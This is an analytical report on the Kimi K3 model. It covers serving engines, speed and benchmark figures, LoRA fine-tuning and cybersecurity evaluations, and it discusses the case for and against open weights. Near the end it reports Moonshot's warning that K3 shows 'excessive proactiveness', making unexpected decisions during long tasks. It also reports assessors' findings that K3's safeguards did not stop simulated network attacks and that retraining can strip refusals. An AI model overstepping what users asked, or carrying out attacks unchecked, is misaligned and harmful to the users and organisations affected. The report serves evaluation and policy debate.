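SGLang uses ReplaySSM, which leaves the original matrix unchanged during the check and stores only the inputs to each update, which are the key, value, retention factors and write strength. Once K3 has accepted three tokens, the engine repeats those three updates on the original matrix. The stored inputs take 16 KB per matrix instead of 512 KB, or 32 times less, and total about 110 MB per request.

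ReplaySSM frees enough memory for a server to handle several times as many requests at once, though it doesn't speed up individual steps. It has to reproduce the state exactly, because any error stays in the state and affects later tokens. An early version recalculated the retention factors with a slightly different formula, and the state gradually drifted from the right values even though the outputs looked correct. The final version uses the stored factors and reproduces the state bit for bit.

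### What the speed figures count

LMSYS reports several speeds for SGLang, all measured on GB300s, that count different things.

| Tokens per second | GPUs | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| 44.3, later 112.5 | 8 | Output for one request without speculation, before and after optimization |
| About 423 | 8 | Output for one request with SGLang's DSpark model |
| 541 | 8 | Combined output of 48 coding sessions |
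| 2,633 per GPU | 32 | Total throughput for many requests, with 16 GPUs for prefill and 16 for decode |

Fifteen rounds of optimization raised the speed from 44.3 to 112.5 tokens per second. When serving one request, a GPU spends much of its time starting hundreds of small operations and waiting for other GPUs. Faster communication brought the largest gain, 27.6 tokens per second, although part of that came from other changes merged into SGLang. vLLM reached similar speeds without speculative decoding, with 111 tokens per second on 8 GPUs and 118 on 16, so doubling the number of GPUs made a single request only about 6% faster.

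The figure of 2,633 helps estimate a host's capacity, but it doesn't measure how fast a user gets an answer. Total throughput normally includes the tokens a server reads as well as those it writes. SGLang's guide gives a newer result of 2,808 tokens per second per GPU, for requests with about 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens. Only about 310 of the 2,808 would be output tokens, and each user got 18.7 tokens per second. A host can give each user over 86 tokens per second by using more of its GPUs for decode, but this lowers its total throughput.

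SemiAnalysis later ran independent tests with AgentX, a benchmark based on coding agents. *Fastest GPU for Kimi K3* compares systems at 50 tokens per second per user, so a system can't rank first by serving many people very slowly. Nvidia's GB300 NVL72 led with 8,047 tokens per second per GPU. SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on MI355X* reports that AMD's MI355X reached 1,622 with vLLM at the same user speed, at a cost of $0.26 to $0.36 per million total tokens depending on the rental price. These figures are not comparable with SGLang's 2,633, because coding agents send much longer prompts and repeat most of their history.

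The choice of engine can change how GPUs rank. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 on AgentX* found that the MI355X with AMD's engine, ATOM, gave more performance per dollar than the GB300 NVL72 with vLLM when requests took 40 to 60 seconds. Nvidia's older Hopper GPUs, which include the H100 and H200, could barely serve K3.

### Fine-tuning with LoRA adapters

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) fine-tunes a model without changing its original weights. It adds two thin matrices, together called an adapter, beside each large matrix and trains only the adapter. For a 7,168 by 7,168 matrix, an adapter of rank 32, the rank LMSYS used, has about 459,000 numbers, compared with 51 million in the full matrix.

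LMSYS trained K3 this way on 64 GB300s with Miles, a reinforcement learning program from the SGLang team. SGLang generated the practice answers with the original 4-bit weights and added the adapters' contribution in 16 bits. After each update, Miles had to send SGLang only the new adapters.

In a 12-hour training run on mathematics problems, K3's score on the 2024 AIME, an American school competition, rose from 43.3% to 76.7% (from 13 to 23 of 30 problems). The test counted any answer longer than 4,096 tokens as wrong. K3 usually reasons at length, so it may have improved largely by learning to finish sooner. The run is better evidence that the training software works than that K3 improved at mathematics, because the probabilities that Miles and SGLang computed for the same tokens stayed equally close throughout and the score was still rising when the run ended. A run of this size would cost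 about $7,000 at Runpod's price of $9 per GPU-hour for B300s.

### What an operator must get right

K3 needs its earlier reasoning as well as its answers in the chat history, because Moonshot AI trained it with that reasoning included. Many chat programs keep only the answers. On its model card, Moonshot gives the example of a user who asks for three random numbers. K3 lists five in its reasoning and answers with the first three. If the user then asks for the other two, K3 can give them only if the program has sent the reasoning back. In a coding session, the missing reasoning might explain why K3 had rejected a fix. The program must also return K3's tool calls unchanged.

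At release, vLLM disabled prefix caching for K3 by default, so operators had to turn it on. Without it, the answers are still correct, but the server reprocesses an agent's entire history at every turn.

Agents also have to check K3's tool calls. vLLM's developers occasionally saw K3 write a call in a format that the engine's parser didn't recognize, which left the agent with an empty list of calls. They recommend retrying when this happens or having the engine restrict K3's output to the expected format.

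A Python program builds K3's prompts, instead of the usual text template. In vLLM, this keeps the markers that separate parts of a conversation distinct from text from users or tools. An operator who writes a simpler template could let a user's text pass for a system instruction.

K3 also needs a high limit on output length, because it reasons at length before answering. According to vLLM's developers, low test scores are more often caused by the engine cutting answers off than by K3 getting them wrong. They checked their own setup on the science test GPQA Diamond, where K3 scored 93.9%, close to Moonshot's 93.5%. A test like this is worth repeating after any change to the engine or hardware, because an error like the one in the early version of ReplaySSM is hard to notice in individual answers.

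## What the evaluations show and what the report leaves out

Moonshot AI published scores for Kimi K3 and five other models on 45 benchmarks. K3 scored highest on 14, but on four of those Moonshot gives no score for one of K3's two strongest rivals, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Moonshot concedes that both rivals are better overall. The other three models, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2, beat K3 on only three benchmarks. Outside testers ranked the models in much the same order in July 2026.

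### Strong at long jobs, weaker at hard science

| Benchmark | Kind of task | Kimi K3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | Finding obscure facts on the web | 91.2 | 88.0 | 90.4 | – |
| ProgramBench | Programming | 77.8 | 76.8 | 77.6 | 63.7 |
| SWE-Marathon | Very long programming jobs | 42.0 | 35.0 | 39.0 | 13.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Work in a command line | 88.3 | 88.0 | 88.8 | 82.7 |
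| DeepSWE | Programming | 67.5 | 70.0 | 73.0 | 46.2 |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Operating a computer | 58.3 | 66.1 | 62.6 | – |
| HLE-Full, without tools | Expert questions | 43.5 | 53.3 | 44.5 | – |
| HLE-Full, with tools | Expert questions | 56.0 | 63.0 | 58.0 | – |
| CritPt | Research-level physics | 23.4 | 28.6 | 32.3 | 20.9 |

K3 did best on jobs that take many steps with tools, such as searching the web and writing software. Several of its leads are tiny, including 0.2 points over GPT-5.6 Sol on ProgramBench and 0.1 over Claude Fable 5 on a spreadsheet test. Moonshot gives no margins of error, so these results are better read as ties.

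K3's clearest weakness is hard science. On HLE-Full (Humanity's Last Exam), Fable 5 leads K3 by almost 10 points without tools and 7 with them, and even the older Opus 4.8 beats it. GPT-5.6 Sol is only 1 or 2 points ahead there but leads by 9 on CritPt. Two of Moonshot's three reinforcement learning domains were for agents, which may partly explain why K3 is better at carrying out tasks than at answering such questions.

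### Agent software, refusals and in-house tests

An agent's score depends partly on its harness. Moonshot usually ran K3 in its own Kimi Code, Claude models in Claude Code and GPT models in Codex. It took many rivals' scores from other publications. Two comparisons suggest that Kimi Code gave K3 little or no advantage. On DeepSWE, K3 scored 67.5 with Kimi Code and 67.3 with the official leaderboard's harness. On Moonshot's in-house coding test, it scored 72.9 with Kimi Code and 73.7 with Claude Code.

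The Terminal-Bench comparison is less reassuring. Moonshot compared the 88.3 that K3 earned in Kimi Code with the 88.0 that the testing firm Artificial Analysis reported for Fable 5. Artificial Analysis lists K3 at 85.0. If the firm tested both models in the same way, Fable 5 is 3 points ahead on this benchmark.

Refusals affect some results more than harnesses do. Fable 5's safeguards hand some requests to a weaker model, a fallback that occurred on 35% of the SWE-Marathon tasks. If Fable 5 failed all of those, it must have solved about 54% of the rest to score 35.0. K3's 7-point lead over Fable 5 is therefore poor evidence of greater ability. Its leads of 3 points over GPT-5.6 Sol and 2 over Opus 4.8 aren't affected by these fallbacks, but they are small. Moonshot also used a version of the benchmark from before its final release and adjusted the speed requirements for Nvidia's H20 chip,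 so K3's 42.0 isn't directly comparable with scores on the official tasks.

The in-house coding test, Kimi Code Bench 2.0, includes cybersecurity tasks that trigger rivals' safeguards. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 64.8, with its safeguards triggered on 10 of the 80 tasks. If those 10 tasks scored zero, it averaged about 74 on the other 70, slightly more than K3's 72.9 on all 80. Fable 5 had 13 fallbacks and one refusal but still came first with 76.9. A security company may reasonably prefer a model that doesn't refuse its work, but the scores reflect the rivals' usage rules as well as their skill.

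Moonshot designed two of the 45 benchmarks, Kimi Code Bench and a vision test called PerceptionBench. A developer can easily write tests that resemble the tasks it trained on. But K3 came second on both, so all 14 of its first places were on other benchmarks.

### Outside measurements

Artificial Analysis (2026) tested K3 the day after its launch and gave it 57 on its Intelligence Index, which combined nine evaluations. That put K3 third, behind Fable 5 (60) and GPT-5.6 Sol (59), according to *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works*. The next open-weight model, GLM-5.2, scored 51, so K3 was closer to the best closed model than to GLM-5.2. By the time Moonshot wrote its technical report, K3 had fallen to fourth, according to arxiviq.

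K3 also did well on tests with private questions. AA-Briefcase gives a model realistic office projects with thousands of input files, all of them private, so leaked questions can't explain K3's result. Artificial Analysis measured an Elo rating (a score based on head-to-head comparisons) of 1543 for K3 and 1574 for Fable 5. However, K3 took nearly an hour per task and cost more to run than Opus 4.8.

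K3's costs look better on the wider index, where it averaged $0.94 per task, compared with $1.04 for GPT-5.6 Sol, $1.80 for Opus 4.8 and $0.32 for GLM-5.2. It used about a fifth fewer output tokens than Kimi K2.6, but Moonshot had raised the price from $4 to $15 per million. As a result, K3's output for the whole index cost nearly $2,000, compared with about $660 for K2.6.

One result that got worse was the "hallucination rate" on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, which rose from 39% for K2.6 to 51% for K3. The rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model failed to get right, which also include those it declined to answer, so it doesn't mean that half of K3's answers were false. The table converts the published rates into results per 100 questions. The last column comes from a newer version of the test.

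| Per 100 questions | Kimi K2.6 | Kimi K3, max effort | Kimi K3, low effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 33 | 46 | 42 |
| Wrong | 26 | 28 | 44 |
| Declined | 41 | 26 | 14 |

At max effort, K3 gave many more right answers than K2.6 and only slightly more wrong ones, and it declined to answer less often. At low effort, K3 gives wrong answers about as often as right ones, so that setting seems much riskier for factual work.

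In the WebDev Arena, people compare two models' attempts at the same web page and pick the better one. Neurohive reports that K3 led with an Elo rating of 1,678, ahead of Fable 5 with 1,634. A 44-point gap means voters would prefer K3 about 56% of the time. genaiassembling calls this the first time an open model beat every closed one in a blind coding comparison. The arena covers only web front ends, where looks count for a lot, so its results are weak evidence of whether a model can repair a large program.

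Some commentators thought the scores overstated K3's ability. In *On Kimi K3*, thezvi argues that K3 is probably less useful in practice than its benchmarks suggest, and that at max effort it uses far more tokens than Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol typically need. He put it about six months behind the best closed models, based mainly on a preliminary, unofficial score on another combined index that placed it between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. He wrote this before the weights came out, when few people had been able to try the model.

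A later study supports K3's high ranking, but a much cheaper model did about as well when both were allowed more messages. Garg, Gottumukkala and colleagues (2026), in *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights*, tested 26 models on defensive security work. Each model read a report about an attack, searched system logs for traces of it and wrote a rule to detect it. The benchmark normally allows 70 messages per task, and a model that runs out before finishing a task scores zero on it. Under that limit K3 came first with 0.69 out of 1, but its lead over GPT-5.6 Sol was well within the margin of error. With a limit of 300 messages, the small open-weight model GLM-5.3-flash scored 0.74 and K3 scored 0.72. That run cost $2 for GLM-5.3-flash and $32 for K3. GLM-5.3-flash scored only 0.70 in another run, so the two are about equally good at this work.

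Moonshot AI admits to weaknesses that most benchmarks miss. It says there is a "noticeable gap in user experience" between K3 and its two main rivals. It also warns of "excessive proactiveness", meaning that K3 may make decisions the user didn't expect when it runs into a minor problem or an unclear request during a long task. Moonshot therefore advises developers to write explicit limits into the system prompt.

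In *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined 100 real coding sessions and found that 56% of the first instructions left out something the project turned out to need. They built 64 tasks in which an agent could discover the missing requirements by investigating. In one example, a user asks for a feature that retries failed payments, but the logs show that many "failed" payments did go through, so a simple retry would charge customers twice. The researchers tested 12 models, including Kimi models. The eight they class as frontier models scored 53 to 67 percentage points lower with the incomplete instruction than with a full one. An agent that acts on its own initiative, as K3 does, may therefore still miss what the user needs.

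### Where K3 stands in December 2026

Moonshot's best model is now K3.1 Pro, which Franzen describes as K3 with further post-training. It became available as a service on October 23 and costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, a third less than K3. Its download page, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, lists a separate "kimi-k3.1-pro" license, so a company that has checked the K3 License would still need to check this one.

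K3.1 Pro scored 55 on the Artificial Analysis index in October (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58, while Gemini 4 Argon, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 each scored 53. Willison had never seen an open-weight model rank so high against closed ones.

Artificial Analysis made the index harder after K3 scored 57, so the 55 is not a decline. Otherwise, Fable 5.1's score of 53 would mean it was much worse than Fable 5, which scored 60 in July. Raschka's *AA Intelligence Index* lists the contents of version 5.0, which gives equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science and general ability and includes several newer tests.

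The same change makes K3 look worse than it did at launch. The firm's current page gives K3 an index score of 17, but only at low effort. K3's Terminal-Bench scores are a better sign of how the field has moved. It scores 85.0% on version 2.1 and 12.6% on the newer version 4.0. Many of the July comparisons used tests on which the best models had nearly reached the maximum score, so a stronger model had little room to show its lead.

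Artificial Analysis now labels K3 as deprecated and recommends K3.1 Pro instead. K3 is also expensive for an open-weight model. Companies that rent a model have little reason to start with K3. Companies that have already fine-tuned it, or checked its license and set up servers to run it, can keep using it indefinitely.

### Cybersecurity

According to arxiviq, K3 was good at finding unknown flaws in open-source programs in Moonshot's own tests, but often failed to turn a flaw into a complete, working attack.

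The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) came to a similar conclusion a few days before the weights came out. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) places K3 well below the strongest American models and above GLM-5.2, previously the most capable open-weight model in this field. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. It finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. AISI and CAISI conclude that K3 could attack a small, poorly defended network by itself if told to and given initial access.

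They also found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. This is the most reliable public finding about K3's refusals, though it covers only cybersecurity.

The comparison has limits, most of which the institutes point out. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. K3's overall rating is uncertain because it came from a single benchmark of 41 tasks. The institutes also switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their maximum capability. Woodward and Rogoyski note that the public versions of those models would therefore behave differently. Someone with bad intentions may be choosing between K3 and a closed model that refuses, in which case K3's disadvantage would be smaller than the scores suggest.

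The security company Irregular tested its own copy of K3 for *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. K3 was the first open-weight model to complete any challenge in Irregular's set of multi-stage attacks. Publicly evaluated closed models first did so in early 2026. K3 completed none of the challenges in the hardest set, which involves research on real software. Irregular thinks K3 lacks reliability over long tasks more than it lacks security knowledge.

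### What publishing the weights changes

The developer of a hosted model can watch for misuse, ban accounts, repair its safeguards and withdraw the model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that the developer loses these options permanently when it publishes the weights. Anyone can then run an unmonitored copy. The copy keeps its trained refusals at first, but further training can often remove them easily.

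K3 had few safeguards for users to remove, at least in cybersecurity. The bigger effect of releasing the weights is that Moonshot can no longer add safeguards to the copies people downloaded in July, or recall them. China Daily's *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (2026) reports that the company deliberately limited K3.1 Pro's ability to carry out cyberattacks, but those limits don't affect the downloaded copies of K3. K3 is too large to run on ordinary computers, though a criminal group could rent a suitable server by the hour.

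Moonshot's launch post hardly discusses risks. thezvi adds that the company did not submit K3 for a voluntary 30-day White House review, and that early users reported finding no safeguards against misuse in biology. These scattered reports are weak evidence, and a careful test by an outside institute would be more useful.

AISI's main argument is that a shorter gap between closed and open-weight models gives defenders less time. During that gap, defenders can use the best closed models to find and repair weaknesses before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. Before K3, AISI found that the best open-weight models were as capable in cybersecurity as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier, compared with 6 to 10 months in most of 2025.

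Supporters of open models answer that defenders need them too. AISI says that open weights let an organization keep its data private, adapt the model and rely on a version that no provider can change or withdraw, and that some safety research is impossible without them. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Hugging Face used open-weight models to respond to the July break-in by OpenAI's models. Closed models can hinder such work by refusing requests, as they did on Moonshot's coding test. The study by Garg and colleagues suggests that open models can match closed ones at writing detection rules. In the week of K3's release, 25 companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and IBM, published a letter asking Congress not to restrict open models prematurely.

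Keeping a model closed doesn't prevent misuse either. In 2025 a state-sponsored group used Anthropic's closed coding agent to spy on about 30 organizations, with the AI doing most of the technical work. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that the attackers relied on familiar weaknesses, such as unpatched systems and default passwords, which organizations can fix regardless of which models exist. But the case also supports AISI, because Anthropic detected the campaign through the attackers' use of its service. If they had run K3 on their own servers, Moonshot would have had no way to notice.

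The risk from K3 itself appears moderate, because stronger closed models already existed and K3 rarely completed a full attack. This argument becomes harder for supporters of open models to make with each release that comes closer to the best closed models. AISI is concerned about abilities like those of the strongest closed models of April 2026, which K3 had not reached.

### What Moonshot has not disclosed

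The K2 report gave the number of training tokens. Moonshot has not published that number for K3, nor several others that would help outsiders judge its claims.

| Not disclosed | What outsiders cannot check |
|---|---|
| Number of training tokens | How much of K3's improvement came from more data |
| Total training computation | Whether the claimed 2.5-fold efficiency gain held at full size |
| Chips used for training | US officials' claims about restricted Nvidia chips |
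| Cost of training | Whether K3 was cheaper to develop than its American rivals |
| Sources of the data | Whether it included test questions, copyrighted books or other models' output |
| Safety training, if any | Which requests Moonshot meant K3 to refuse |

The number of training tokens would be enough to estimate roughly how much computation K3's training took. If K3 was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, as K2 was, its 104 billion activated parameters would have required about 10²⁵ operations, three times as many as K2. With 40 trillion tokens, training would have required 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations. Without the token count, readers can't tell whether K3 is better mainly because of its design or because Moonshot used much more computation to train it.

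Moonshot's footnotes mention that it ran some of the benchmarks on H20 chips, which shows only that it had some for testing.

If Moonshot published a cost figure for K3, readers would need to check what it included. thezvi recalls that in early 2025 many people compared the computing cost of a single DeepSeek training run, about $6 million, with the entire budgets of American companies. A useful figure would have to include failed experiments, staff and the nine specialized models that Moonshot trained and then merged.

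Outsiders can partly make up for the missing information about data sources. They can write new questions, as Artificial Analysis does for its private tests, and see whether K3 does as well on them as on public ones. With the weights, they can also give K3 the start of a book and check whether it continues word for word. This can show that K3 memorized the text, but a failure to recite it does not prove that the text was absent from the training data.
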